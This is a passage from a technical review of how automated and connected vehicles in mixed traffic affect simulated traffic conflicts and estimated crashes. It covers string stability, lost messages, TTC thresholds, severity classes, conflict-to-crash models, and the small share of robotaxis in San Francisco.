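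### Falling back to the vehicle's own sensors

Garg and Bouroche (2023), in *Can listening to more neighbours help CAVs be faster and safer?*, say that most cooperative controllers switch to ACC if the vehicle ahead is not connected or its messages fail. At a 10% share, nine in ten connected vehicles would be using ACC at any moment and keeping its longer gap.

Switching from cooperative following to ACC can itself cause braking. A car following cooperatively at 14 m/s might keep a gap of 8.4 metres. If the connection fails, the ACC equation sets a gap of 15.4 metres. If ACC took over at once, the 7-metre shortfall would make the car brake at 0.23 × 7, or 1.6 m/s², even though the vehicle ahead had not slowed. A human driver behind would see no reason for the braking. A more gradual switch avoids this, but leaves the car close to its leader for longer while it relies only on its sensors.

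The danger depends on how fast the car responds. Suppose the leader brakes at 3.5 m/s² from 14 m/s and the follower then brakes equally hard after a delay. At a time gap of 0.6 seconds, the time to collision (TTC) falls below 1.5 seconds if the delay exceeds about 0.45 seconds. At a time gap of 1.1 seconds, the limit is about 0.87 seconds.

Measured ACC responses are much slower than the near-instant reactions that many simulations give automated vehicles. Lanaud, Ladino and Buisson, in *First Observations about Response Times and Connectivity in a Vehicles Platooning Experiment*, found an average response time of 2.78 seconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for human drivers. They had only 24 usable responses, and these varied widely. Another test that Korbmacher and colleagues review found 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. These tests all measured responses to planned speed changes on test tracks, not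 to emergencies, in cars whose driver is expected to step in. Waymo's recorded cars were similarly slow to respond in ordinary following, but they left much longer gaps.

### When a small slowdown grows

Suppose a driver briefly slows by 5 km/h. If the next vehicle slows by 4 km/h and the one after that by 3 km/h, the disturbance dies out, and engineers call the line of vehicles string stable. If the following vehicles instead slow by 6 km/h and then 7 km/h, the line is string unstable, and a vehicle far enough back may have to stop.

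For small disturbances, a formula gives the answer. Near steady driving, most car-following models can be approximated by

$$\frac{d\tilde v}{dt} = A\,\tilde s + B\,\tilde v + C\,\tilde v_L$$

where the tildes mark small departures from the steady gap and speeds. Korbmacher and colleagues, drawing on a textbook by Treiber and Kesting and on earlier work by Tordeux, give the condition for string stability as

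$$A > 0, \qquad B < 0, \qquad B^2 - C^2 \ge 2A$$

For the ACC equation, $A = k_1$, $B = -(k_1T+k_2)$ and $C = k_2$, and the condition becomes

$$k_1T^2 + 2k_2T \ge 2$$

With the values fitted to the Infiniti, the left-hand side is 0.43, so a line of these cars is unstable. To be stable, they would need a time gap of about 2.7 seconds, which is longer than the standard provides for. The formula also ignores delays in the sensors and brakes, which make stability harder.

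Road tests gave similar results. Milanés and Shladover drove four cars in a line on public roads while the first varied its speed between about 92 and 106 km/h. With ACC, each car overshot the speed changes more than the one ahead of it, but with CACC the changes did not grow. The researchers attribute the instability to delays in sensing and actuation, and note that earlier simulations had found stable lines because they left out these delays.

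In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven car models from 2018 and found all of them string unstable. In a line of seven identical ACC cars behind a lead car, a slowdown of 6 mph grew to 25 mph before the last car's ACC switched itself off. Korbmacher and colleagues, citing the later journal version, give 19 mph instead of 25 mph for the same experiment. By either figure, the slowdown grew by roughly a fifth from each car to the next.

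These cars had driver assistance, and the tests took place above 25 mph (40 km/h), the minimum speed for ACC in four of the models. Such lines would also be extremely rare if few vehicles had ACC. If 10% had it, only one in 100,000 sequences of five vehicles would be all ACC cars.

ACC cars can still amplify a disturbance when they are not next to each other, because it passes through every vehicle in turn. If two vehicles in a queue each enlarge it by 20% and the human drivers pass it on unchanged, it grows by 44% in total. However, *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) cautions that human driving may be string unstable too, so an unstable ACC system is not necessarily worse. In a well-known Japanese experiment, 22 people driving round a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle.

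Korbmacher and colleagues describe an experiment by Stern and others with 21 vehicles on a circular track. Traffic became noticeably smoother when a single vehicle began to follow automatically with a long time gap, so a share of 5% was enough to damp the waves. A low share of automated vehicles can therefore make traffic steadier or less steady, depending on whether they amplify disturbances more than the human drivers they replace.

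### Followers modelled on recorded driving

Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, compared the two using recordings of real vehicles. They split the recordings into more than ten million overlapping four-second pieces and fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to each. They then trained a second model to generate realistic parameters for each follower-leader pairing at a given speed. The "automated" recordings include Waymo's and Lyft's cars and tests of commercial ACC, so part of this group is driver assistance.

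With these parameters, they calculated how much random lines of 100 vehicles would amplify a small disturbance. The ranges in the second column cover the four pairings. The third column gives the 95th percentile for the mix of vehicles that amplified most.

| Speed | Followers that amplify some disturbance | Highest amplification from first to last vehicle | Typical shortest period amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
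| 36 km/h | 57–67% | about 3.5 times | 1 minute |
| 72 km/h | 27–53% | about 1.4 times | 10 minutes |
| 108 km/h | 14–24% | below 1.05 times | 26 minutes |

Automated followers were more prone than human followers to amplify slow disturbances in most of the conditions tested. The difference was clear at 72 and 108 km/h. At 36 km/h, the speed closest to city driving, both kinds of follower strongly amplified disturbances, so there is less reason to expect that replacing a human driver with an automated vehicle would make traffic less steady.

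The amplification of 3.5 also requires a high share of automated vehicles that travel in bunches. Lyu and colleagues describe bunching with a number $O$, which is zero for random order. The chance that the vehicle behind an automated one is also automated is

$$p + O\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share. At a share of 20% and an $O$ of 0.5, this chance is 60% instead of 20%, and 12% of all pairs consist of two automated vehicles instead of 4%. Robotaxis that gather in the same districts could bunch in this way well before their citywide share is high.

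The researchers calculate total amplification by multiplying the individual followers' responses, so changing the order of the same responses does not change the total, although they explain that amplification accumulates when automated vehicles follow one another. Bunching can matter only because followers drive differently behind an automated leader, and because it makes the number of automated vehicles vary more from one line of 100 to the next. The vehicles in this study exchange no messages, but for vehicles with CACC, bunching would have an additional benefit because more of them would have a connected leader.

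The automated followers also kept longer time gaps than the human followers at 36 km/h, and shorter ones at the two higher speeds. Longer gaps reduce the number of vehicles a street can carry, but they give each follower more time to brake. In a city, the lower capacity could increase conflicts, while the extra braking time could reduce them.

### From speed waves to conflicts on city streets

Measured disturbances grew in the tests with ACC cars, and Lyu and colleagues calculated the same from recorded driving. Neither the testers nor Lyu and colleagues counted conflicts, so it is an inference that growing disturbances produce more of them. The Munich simulation offers some support, since conflicts there were more frequent when speeds varied more, but speeds in a city vary for many reasons besides string instability.

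Slow waves alone would hardly ever count as conflicts. Suppose the first vehicle in a line travelling at 10 m/s varies its speed by 0.5 m/s either way over a minute. If the line amplifies this variation 3.5 times, the last vehicle's speed varies by 1.75 m/s either way. If each vehicle repeats its leader's movements two seconds later, the closing speed never exceeds about 0.4 m/s, and with a gap of 17 metres the TTC stays above 40 seconds. Conflicts become likely only if the wave grows until vehicles nearly stop and drivers behind approach them fast. Lyu and colleagues found persistent slow-moving waves on a simulated circular road once traffic was dense enough. A conflict count would be most informative at the backs of such waves.

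Faster disturbances are more dangerous. In a simulation by Milanés and Shladover, the first car slowed gently from 30 to 26 m/s, and the fourth ACC car behind it had to brake to 20 m/s. But damping such disturbances can also raise the risk of a collision. According to Zhao and colleagues, a vehicle that brakes more gently than its leader smooths traffic but shrinks the gap ahead of it. They added a filter that overrides the smooth controller when the gap becomes unsafe. Without such a filter, a controller could reduce speed waves and still increase conflicts.

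Signals and short blocks limit how far a disturbance can grow. If 99 followers amplify it 3.5 times in total, each adds about 1.3% on average, and the 19 followers in a queue of twenty add 27%. At 36 km/h, only disturbances with a period of at least a minute grow, and a vehicle covers 600 metres in that time. Road segments in the Athens model average little more than 100 metres, so the vehicle would usually meet a red light, a turn or a bus stop before one period ended.

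A red light also stops the whole queue, which is a far larger disturbance than any the formula covers. At signals, following conflicts depend mostly on how vehicles approach the stationary queue and how they set off again. String instability is therefore a weak explanation for extra conflicts on a street with closely spaced signals. It is more plausible on long urban arterials and motorways.

Arvin, Khattak and colleagues (2021) found similar results when they simulated a single junction in *Safety evaluation of connected and automated vehicles in mixed traffic*. They controlled automated vehicles with ACC or CACC, and adjusted the human drivers' acceleration and braking to data from real connected vehicles. They counted following conflicts and measured how much speeds varied. Safety improved only marginally at low shares of ACC vehicles, but substantially above 40%. Adding CACC improved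 safety further at lower shares. The study did not find the rise in conflicts that string instability would lead one to expect.

### Lost messages

A connected vehicle ahead helps only if its messages arrive. Garg and Bouroche simulated seven kilometres of the M50 motorway near Dublin in the morning peak, with connected automated vehicles that broadcast their position and speed ten times a second. One version of the vehicles' controller used messages from the vehicle directly ahead, and another used messages from every connected vehicle within range ahead. The researchers tested both versions with perfect communication and with 70% of messages lost.

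Using messages from more vehicles reduced conflicts, mostly at high shares of connected and automated vehicles, where there were more vehicles to receive messages from. Losing messages substantially increased conflicts at shares of 20%, 40% and 70% with either controller. When all vehicles were connected and automated, there were no conflicts even when messages were lost.

The increase is relative to the same share of connected vehicles with perfect communication, so it does not show that a few connected vehicles are worse than none. The exception at 100% may also come from the settings, because Garg and Bouroche chose the 0.8-second time gap and the strength of the controller's responses in tests where every vehicle was connected. They acknowledge that other shares need separate tests. The same settings may be too tight behind a human driver.

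A loss of 70% may be too pessimistic when few vehicles are connected, because radio channels become crowded as more vehicles transmit. In the South Carolina simulation by Bello and colleagues, without any attack, 61% of the messages from traffic signals arrived when 10% of vehicles were connected and automated, but only 26% arrived when 90% were. If each loss were independent, five messages in a row would be lost 0.9% of the time at the 10% share and 22% of the time at the 90% share. The vehicles in that simulation begin to switch to their fallback after half a second without a message, or five lost messages in a row.

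Those vehicles also relied on the messages to decide whether to stop at the signal, and they ran red lights more often as fewer messages arrived. This risk grows with their share of traffic, whereas the usual concern is about the early years, when the share is low. A vehicle that reads the lights with its cameras would avoid the problem. The delivery rates come from a radio model that still needs checking against field measurements, but messages do get lost in practice. Lanaud and colleagues analysed test-track data in which the fourth follower in a line of CACC cars responded later than it should have if every message had reached it, and they suspect a communication fault.

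### Connected cars with human drivers

A human driver can receive warnings and signal timings even if the car directly ahead is not connected. Their effect depends on how that driver responds and on the unequipped drivers nearby. A driver who slows on a green light because of a dashboard prompt may surprise the person behind just as much as Oliveira's automated vehicles, which also slowed on green.

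Milanés and Shladover describe an experiment by Schakel and others in which a display told the drivers of 50 vehicles when to accelerate or brake, and stop-and-go waves became significantly weaker. Every vehicle had the display, so the result does not apply when only a few vehicles have one. Zhao and colleagues calculated that, in mixed traffic, an automated vehicle can better smooth the traffic behind it if it receives data from a human-driven car ahead. If it receives data from a human-driven car behind, it can adjust its speed to protect that driver.

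When connected vehicles receive route advice, conflicts can instead fall at low shares of connected vehicles and rise at higher ones. Genders (2014), in *A Microsimulation Approach Assessing the Impact of Connected Vehicle*, simulated a road network with work zones, where connected cars received warnings and directions to faster routes. Events with a critically low TTC were 5% to 10% less frequent when 20% to 40% of vehicles were connected. At higher shares safety declined, because so many drivers took detours that the average trip became longer. The US Department of Transportation's *Impact of Connected Vehicle on Work Zone Network Safety* (2016) puts the turning point at about 40%.

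A conflict rate per kilometre might not show this decline. If detours made the average trip 10% longer and the rate per kilometre stayed the same, the average trip would involve 10% more conflicts. Genders also tested three models of how drivers respond to the directions, and the results depended strongly on the model. The turning point of 40% may therefore not apply to another network, or to drivers who ignore the directions more often.

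## Whether more conflicts mean more crashes

More conflicts mean more crashes only if the extra conflicts are about as likely to end in a crash as existing ones. That likelihood may change as the fleet changes. If an automated vehicle brakes sooner than a person would, it can recover from a shorter time to collision (TTC), and two vehicles that meet at a lower speed do less damage if they collide. Researchers have tried to allow for these differences with special TTC limits, severity classes and formulas that convert conflicts into crashes.

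### Limits for automated followers

Researchers have not agreed on a TTC limit for conflicts in which the follower is automated. Some apply the usual 1.5 seconds to all vehicles. Virdi's team cut both of SSAM's limits to a third, which gave 0.5 seconds for TTC and 1.65 seconds for post-encroachment time (PET). The Madrid team also reports 0.5 seconds for TTC. Morando and colleagues, whose work Miqdady and colleagues review, lowered the limit only when both vehicles were automated. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2020), in *Crash Severity and Rate Evaluation of Conventional Vehicles in Mixed Fleets*, left out every conflict with an automated follower because they found no accepted limit for such conflicts.

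The last column of the table shows how much each rule would reduce the conflict count if 20% of vehicles were automated but drove exactly like people. It assumes random mixing and TTCs spread evenly between zero and 1.5 seconds.

| Study | Limit for an automated follower | Fall in the count from the rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| Papadoulis and colleagues | 1.5 s | none |
| Morando and colleagues | 1.5 s behind a human, 1.0 or 0.75 s behind an automated vehicle | 1–2% |
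| LEVITATE, first generation | 1.0 s | 7% |
| Guériau and Dusparic | 0.75 s | 10% |
| Virdi and colleagues | 0.5 s | 13% |
| Sinha and colleagues | not counted | 20% |

Sinha and colleagues simulated a ring road and its junctions at Geelong, Australia. They divided their conflict count by the number of human-driven vehicles, which avoids the 20% fall. Conflicts per human-driven vehicle fell until 60% of vehicles were automated and then rose. This result is evidence against a rise at low shares of automated vehicles, and a lenient limit cannot have caused it. However, the team ran only three random seeds at each share, and much of the network is motorway.

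### How much a faster reaction is worth

The argument for a lower limit is that a computer needs less time to respond. Suppose the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed and the follower is closing in at speed $u$. The gap shrinks by $u\,t_r$ during the reaction time $t_r$, and by another $u^2/2b$ while the follower brakes at rate $b$. Dividing by $u$ gives the shortest TTC from which the follower can still avoid a collision:

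$$TTC_{\text{needed}} = t_r + \frac{u}{2b}$$

The table uses braking of 6 m/s².

| Closing speed | Human reacting in 1.0 s | Automated, 0.5 s | Automated, 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 1.25 s | 0.75 s | 0.35 s |
| 6 m/s | 1.50 s | 1.00 s | 0.60 s |
| 14 m/s | 2.17 s | 1.67 s | 1.27 s |

A faster reaction reduces the reaction term in the formula but not the braking term, because braking takes just as long whoever is driving. It therefore justifies subtracting the difference in reaction time from the limit, but not dividing the limit by three. A car approaching a stationary queue at 50 km/h (a closing speed of 14 m/s) needs a TTC of 1.27 seconds even if it reacts in 0.1 seconds.

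A limit of 0.5 seconds can miss events that most passengers would call near misses. If a car brakes steadily at rate $b$ and stops a distance $g$ behind a stationary vehicle, its lowest TTC is $\sqrt{2g/b}$. An emergency stop at 6 m/s² that ends one metre from the vehicle ahead has a lowest TTC of 0.58 seconds, so it would not count as a conflict. The usual limit, however, counts even a comfortable stop at 2 m/s² that ends 2 metres from the vehicle ahead, because its lowest TTC is 1.41 seconds.

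The reaction times in LEVITATE's Manchester simulation hardly support the lower limit for first-generation automated vehicles. These vehicles reacted slightly more slowly than the human drivers but could brake harder. By the formula, they needed 0.07 seconds less than a human at a closing speed of 6 m/s and 0.3 seconds less at 14 m/s, but the project lowered their limit by 0.5 seconds. *A Statistics and Reaction Time based Framework for Impact Prediction* (Hula, de Zwart and colleagues, 2022) used different reaction times for the same project, of 1.5 seconds for people, 1.0 for the first generation and 0.5 for the second. Those values would justify the lower limits.

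A lower limit also makes sense only if the automated vehicle has detected the hazard. Quick reactions don't help when the sensors miss an object, and Sinha and colleagues warn that perception errors may cause new kinds of crashes. Simulations seldom include these errors.

### When the limit decides the result

The choice of limit can reverse a result even when the same limit applies to every vehicle. In *Quantifying the Safety Impact of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles in Motorways*, Miqdady, de Oña and de Oña simulated 4.6 kilometres of the motorway at Granada and compared five limits. The table gives the change in conflicts relative to all-human traffic.

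| TTC limit for all vehicles | 25% automated | 50% automated | 100% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | +39.5% | +11.4% | −47.1% |
| 1.0 s | −21.5% | −39.3% | −77.2% |
| 1.5 s | −2.6% | −35.9% | −82.7% |
| 2.0 s | +1.8% | −29.8% | −80.5% |
| 2.5 s | +34.1% | −3.7% | −68.4% |

When all vehicles are automated, conflicts decrease whichever time-to-collision (TTC) limit is used to define them. When 25% are automated, the change ranges from a 22% decrease to a 40% increase, depending on the limit. The increase at the 0.5-second limit is troubling because it involves the closest encounters, although simulation faults also tend to produce very low TTCs.

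Lowering the limit only for automated followers matters most when many of their conflicts fall just below the old limit, as in Munich. In Fortaleza, where most followers in conflicts were human, the change made no significant difference (p = 0.684), so the rise in conflicts there cannot be explained by applying a human limit to automated vehicles.

### Severity classes

In this research, the severity of a conflict usually means how close the vehicles came to colliding, as measured by TTC and PET, while the severity of a crash means how much harm it does, which depends on speed, mass and angle. Sinha and colleagues found that conflict severity can rise while crash severity falls. When 90% of vehicles were automated, the conflicts of human followers had shorter TTCs and PETs than in all-human traffic, but the speed differences in simulated collisions were smaller. The finding about speed is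 weaker than the one about TTC and PET, because those collisions were cases with a PET of zero, which often come from faults in the simulator.

A severity class combines both meanings. *In Search of Severity Dimensions of Traffic Conflicts* (Miqdady, de Oña and de Oña, 2023) scores each conflict from its TTC and the two vehicles' speeds and directions. Oliveira's five levels also combine TTC with MaxDeltaV, the change in velocity expected in a crash.

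In simulations by Miqdady and colleagues, high-severity conflicts fell considerably once 50% of vehicles had some automation, and by 75.5% when every vehicle was at Level 4. Conflicts also had milder consequences when the following vehicle was at Level 3 or 4. These results fit the argument that automation makes conflicts less harmful, but the large reductions came at higher shares of automated vehicles than those at which other studies find a rise in conflicts.

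An invented example shows how harm could fall even when conflicts rise. Suppose traffic has 100 conflicts with no automated vehicles and 130 when 20% of vehicles are automated. The last column gives the assumed risk of injury per conflict, compared with the mildest class.

| TTC | MaxDeltaV | No automated vehicles | 20% automated | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.5 s | below 4 m/s | 60 | 100 | 1 |
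| under 1.0 s | below 4 m/s | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| 1.0–1.5 s | 4 m/s or more | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| under 1.0 s | 4 m/s or more | 5 | 3 | 100 |
| **All conflicts** | | **100** | **130** | |
| **Conflicts × risk** | | **910** | **670** | |

Conflicts rise by 30%, but expected harm falls by 26% under the assumed risks. If each step up in severity, by TTC or MaxDeltaV, only doubled the risk, giving values of 1, 2, 2 and 4, harm would rise by 11%. The two fleets would be equally harmful if each step multiplied the risk by about 2.9. Determining whether more conflicts mean more crashes therefore requires measuring how dangerous each severity class is.

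### More conflicts at the shuttle pilot sites

Claims that the extra conflicts are mild should be checked against the number of severe ones. In *Predicting Conflict Severity and Safety Impacts of Automated Vehicles*, Sekadakis, Oikonomou and colleagues analysed simulations of automated shuttle services at five European pilot sites. With the shuttles, conflicts per vehicle-kilometre rose by 27% in Trikala, Greece, by 14% to 29% at Carabanchel in Madrid, and by 1% or 2% at Villaverde and in Graz. They fell by 5% on a campus in Linköping, Sweden.

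The researchers classed conflicts with a TTC of 1 second or less as high severity. By this definition, 67.3% of the conflicts with shuttles were low severity, and they concluded that the extra encounters rarely become critical. But in their table, high-severity conflicts outnumbered low-severity ones per vehicle-kilometre in Graz (0.397 to 0.287) and at Carabanchel (0.013 to 0.004). The definition also leaves out impact speed, so it doesn't measure how much harm a crash would do.

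In their regression, introducing shuttles reduced the odds that a conflict was severe by about 9%. Roughly a third of conflicts were severe, so this lowers the proportion of severe conflicts by about 6%, and their number would still rise if total conflicts increased by more than 7%. If the pooled estimate applied at Carabanchel, severe conflicts would have increased there by 7% to 21%. The estimated increase in TTC itself was about 1% and was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

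Crossing conflicts were the most likely to have a TTC of 1 second or less. Rear-end conflicts had 57% lower odds of a TTC that short than crossing conflicts did, with speed change and braking held equal. This fits the San Jose team's view that safety improved there when crossing conflicts fell and rear-end conflicts rose.

### Tarko's conversion from conflicts to crashes

A formula that estimates crashes directly would not require assigning risks to classes. *Estimating the expected number of crashes with traffic conflicts* (Tarko, 2018) proposed one based on how long drivers take to respond. The delay starts when the TTC falls to the limit, $x_c$. If the driver begins to evade after a delay $x$, the TTC has by then shrunk to roughly $x_c - x$, so the delay can be estimated from each conflict's lowest TTC. If the delay reaches $x_c$, the vehicles collide.

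Tarko assumes that the delays follow a Lomax distribution, in which long delays become steadily rarer but never impossible:

$$P(\text{delay} > x) = (1+\theta x)^{-k}$$

A larger $k$ means that long delays are rarer. The expected number of crashes among $n$ events is $n$ times the probability that the delay exceeds $x_c$. It is difficult to estimate both parameters from the data, so Tarko (2022), in *Estimating the Conflict-crash Relationship*, sets $\theta$ to $1/x_c$. The result is then

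$$\text{expected crashes} = n\left(1+\frac{x_c}{x_c}\right)^{-k} = n \cdot 2^{-k}$$

If none of the events was a crash, the maximum-likelihood estimate of $k$ is

$$k = \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(1+x_i/x_c)}$$

In an invented example, five conflicts have a limit of 1.5 seconds and lowest TTCs of 1.4, 1.3, 1.3, 1.1 and 0.9 seconds. The delays are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, and the logarithms add up to 0.888. That gives a $k$ of 5.63, a crash probability of about 2% per conflict and an expected 0.10 crashes across all five. Five conflicts are far too few for a real estimate, but the calculation is the same for a larger sample.

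Tarko applied the method to rear-end conflicts from SHRP2, an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. The table gives the results of a variant that estimates $k$ by least squares.

| Drivers | Limit | Conflicts | $k$ | Crash probability per conflict | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 45–64 | 1.45 s | 47 | 11.26 | 0.04% | 0.019 |
| Men aged 45–64 | 1.45 s | 56 | 9.89 | 0.11% | 0.059 |
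| Men aged 16–24 | 1.25 s | 52 | 7.04 | 0.76% | 0.395 |

The three groups had similar numbers of conflicts, but the young men's conflicts were about 19 times as likely to end in a crash as the women's. The stricter limit for the young men may explain part of the difference. If this probability varies so much among human drivers, researchers cannot assume that it stays the same when a computer drives.

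Small errors in $k$ also have a large effect on the expected number of crashes. If $k$ rose from 10 to 10.43, a 35% rise in conflicts would leave that number unchanged. When Tarko drew repeated samples of 100 conflicts from one group's distribution, the 90% interval for expected crashes ran from 0.16 to 1.02. Varying the assumed $\theta$ moved the average estimate between 0.39 and 0.67. Simulations produce thousands of conflicts, which reduces the random error but not the error from a wrong assumption.

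The most important assumption is that the driver is at first unaware of the hazard, which is reasonable for someone who has looked away from the road. Most simulated drivers never look away, so the delays calculated from their paths reflect the simulation's rules for following other vehicles and changing lanes. The formula still gives a number of crashes for these paths, but that number may not reflect how often real drivers fail to respond.

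### LEVITATE's crash estimates

Sha, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Safety impact of dedicated lanes for connected and autonomous vehicles*, used Tarko's method to convert the Manchester conflicts into crashes. The table shows how conflicts and crashes per vehicle-kilometre changed relative to all-human traffic. The changes in conflicts are sums of rounded figures for each conflict type.

| Share of cars automated | No reserved lane: conflicts | Crashes | Reserved lanes on motorway and major road: conflicts | Crashes | Reserved outer lane on major road: conflicts | Crashes |
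|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −6% | −8% | +5% | +2% | +5% | −3% |
| 40% | −16% | −13% | −15% | −11% | −21% | −17% |
| 60% | −38% | −27% | −34% | −26% | −36% | −28% |
| 80% | −58% | −48% | −56% | −40% | −58% | −45% |

With a reserved outer lane and 20% of cars automated, conflicts rose but the number of crashes estimated from them fell. The differences are small, but they show that estimated crashes do not always rise when conflicts do.

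At automated shares of 40% or more, estimated crashes fell less than conflicts. Sha and colleagues conclude that counting only conflicts may overstate the benefit of automation. The lower TTC limits could explain at least part of the gap, because they exclude the mildest conflicts in which the following vehicle is automated, and these are the least likely to end in a crash. The lower limit alone could also account for the 6% fall in conflicts at a share of 20% without a reserved lane.

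In the Athens study *From conflicts to crashes*, lane-change conflicts had the highest estimated crash rates and rear-end conflicts the lowest. If that is right, an increase made up mostly of rear-end conflicts, as in Madrid, adds fewer crashes than one would expect from the total number of conflicts. But simulators often produce very low TTCs when a lane change goes wrong, and the conversion from conflicts to crashes treats these as the most dangerous events. The high rate for lane changes may therefore be partly artificial.

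For pedestrians and cyclists, whom the conflict count leaves out, LEVITATE used a separate calculation. Hula and colleagues begin with the distance needed to stop from speed $v$:

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Hula and colleagues assume reaction times and braking rates at which, at 14 m/s, a human driver needs 40.6 metres to stop and a first-generation automated vehicle needs 28. A human driver would have to be travelling at 10.8 m/s to stop in 28 metres, so they treat the automated vehicle as if it were travelling at that speed. They then assume that injury crashes vary with the square of speed, which gives a 40% reduction. They apply this reduction to the 30% of crashes for which they hold the pedestrian or cyclist mainly responsible, and assume that automated vehicles prevent all the others.

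When 20% of vehicles are automated, the calculation gives about 16% fewer injury crashes. It can never produce a rise at low shares, because in it every automated vehicle removes a fixed part of the risk and nobody else changes how they behave. It can help estimate what better braking might achieve, but it provides no evidence on whether mixed traffic creates new dangers.

### Extreme value theory

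Hydrologists use extreme value theory to estimate floods larger than any on record from the highest level in each year. Traffic researchers apply it to the closest encounter in each period, or block, of observation. They reverse the sign of TTC, so that a higher value is more dangerous and zero is a collision. If $z$ is the highest value in a block, the theory says that for large enough blocks it approximately follows the generalised extreme value distribution:

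$$P(\text{highest value} \le z) = \exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

Here $\mu$ locates the typical closest encounter, $\sigma$ is the spread, and $\xi$ sets the shape of the tail. The chance of a crash in a block is the chance that the highest value reaches zero:

$$P(\text{crash}) = 1-\exp\left\{-\left[1-\frac{\xi\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

Suppose the closest encounter in a block typically has a TTC of about 4 seconds, so $\mu$ is −4, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. With a $\xi$ of −0.05, the chance of a crash is about 1 in 27,000 per block. With a $\xi$ of −0.10, it is about 1 in 10 million. If $\xi$ is −0.125 or lower, the tail ends at or before zero, so the estimated chance of a crash is zero. A reliable estimate therefore requires data that determine $\xi$ very precisely, which is difficult because extreme encounters are rare.

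Anis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, fitted such distributions to recordings from Waymo's sensors on six arterial networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. From each 20-second clip, they took the closest moment for each pair of vehicles. Their TTC accounts for steering as well as speed, so it covers crossing and merging encounters.

A single clip contains few extremes, so the team used a hierarchical Bayesian model. It estimates all the sites together, using data from the others to improve the estimates for sites with little data, and allows the distribution to vary with the vehicles' speed and acceleration. This lowered the deviance information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises complexity, by 6% to 11% compared with the alternatives. The model therefore describes the near misses better, but showing that it also predicts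 crashes would require comparing its estimates with crash records. That is difficult because Waymo removed the exact places and dates from the recordings.

The method assumes that crashes are extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near misses. This is plausible when drivers misjudge gaps by varying amounts. It is less plausible when a driver never looks up or a computer fails to detect an object, because these failures can cause a crash without a matching series of near misses.

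In simulated traffic, the Krauss model's following rule keeps TTC above a minimum value. A correctly fitted tail of the TTC distribution should therefore end before TTC reaches zero and predict no rear-end crashes from ordinary following. But Tarko's formula always predicts some crashes from the same simulation, because it uses a Lomax tail, which never ends.

### How well conflicts predict crashes

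Li and colleagues cite several studies that found a statistically significant association between conflicts and crashes for human drivers. Part of the association may reflect traffic volume, since busy junctions have more conflicts and more crashes. The association shows that conflicts can help to find dangerous places.

Oikonomou made one of the larger comparisons of simulated conflicts with recorded crashes in the 2026 thesis on Athens. She gave each conflict a crash probability based on its time to collision (TTC), then compared the estimated risk on 122 urban roads with crash records from 2017 to 2019. The roads fell into a low-risk and a high-risk group in both sets of data, and the classification was 87.7% accurate.

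This is better evidence for a rule-based model than the Leeds test gave. However, Oikonomou rescaled both sets of data to run from zero to one before comparing them, so the test can show whether the simulation identifies the more dangerous roads, but not whether it predicts the right number of crashes. The 87.7% figure is also less impressive if one group of roads is much larger than the other. If 85% of the roads were low-risk, labelling every road low-risk would be right 85% of the time.

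Oikonomou then applied the conversion to future fleets. Estimated crash risk rose slightly with the share of vehicles at Levels 2 and 3, which include driver assistance, and fell with the share at Levels 4 and 5. Traffic density, queues, lane changes and the type of junction control had more influence than automation. In a separate analysis of 883,603 conflicts, those between a human-driven and an automated vehicle were the most likely to occur in a hotspot, a small area where conflicts cluster. Hotspots became more likely at early and moderate stages of automation and less likely at high ones.

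The Athens results therefore include a rise in mixed traffic, but the comparison with crash records supports only the starting point, when people drove all the vehicles. The Manchester estimates also lack a check against crashes in mixed traffic, since Sha and colleagues used Tarko's method because they had no suitable crash data for automated vehicles. The number of crashes per conflict in either model could therefore be wrong for mixed traffic. Testing it would require data on conflicts and crashes involving automated vehicles on the same streets, with enough crashes to distinguish a change in the ratio from chance.

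## What crash records from cities with robotaxis show

Waymo now runs driverless taxis in 13 American metropolitan areas, so there are real crash records to compare with the simulations. The records are a good measure of how often the taxis crash, but they show much less about the surrounding traffic, partly because automated vehicles are still rare.

### How small the share is

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly aimed for 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Bloomberg estimated in September that more than 1,200 of Waymo's cars were in the San Francisco area (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

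Waymo's fleet passed 200 million miles without a human at the wheel in February 2026, according to Jang (2026) in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. By the end of June it had reached 271.3 million, according to Waymo's safety data page. Tesla's robotaxis passed 10 million miles in December, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that a human may have supervised some of those miles.

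San Francisco has one of the largest fleets, and its share can be estimated. Waymo's Bay Area total stood at 82.4 million miles in June 2026. EVMagz gives 29.9 million for San Francisco a year earlier, so the cars drove about 52.5 million miles in twelve months. For human drivers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, use federal figures for the San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland. People drove 10,477 million miles there in 2024, leaving out freeways. The share is then

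$$\frac{52.5}{10{,}477+52.5} \approx 0.5\%$$

The human mileage is uncertain because it jumped from 8,153 million in 2023, possibly because of a data error. The lower figure would give a share of 0.6%. Any miles that Waymo's cars drove on freeways would reduce the estimate. The share is higher where the cars concentrate. If the places they served had a quarter of the region's traffic, it would be about 2% there.

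The lowest share of automated vehicles above zero that most simulations test is 10% to 25%, which is 20 to 50 times the regional share of about 0.5%. At the regional share, a driver who follows twenty different vehicles on the way to work has about a 10% chance of following an automated one. If Waymo's mileage in the region grew fivefold, the share would still be only about 2.4%.
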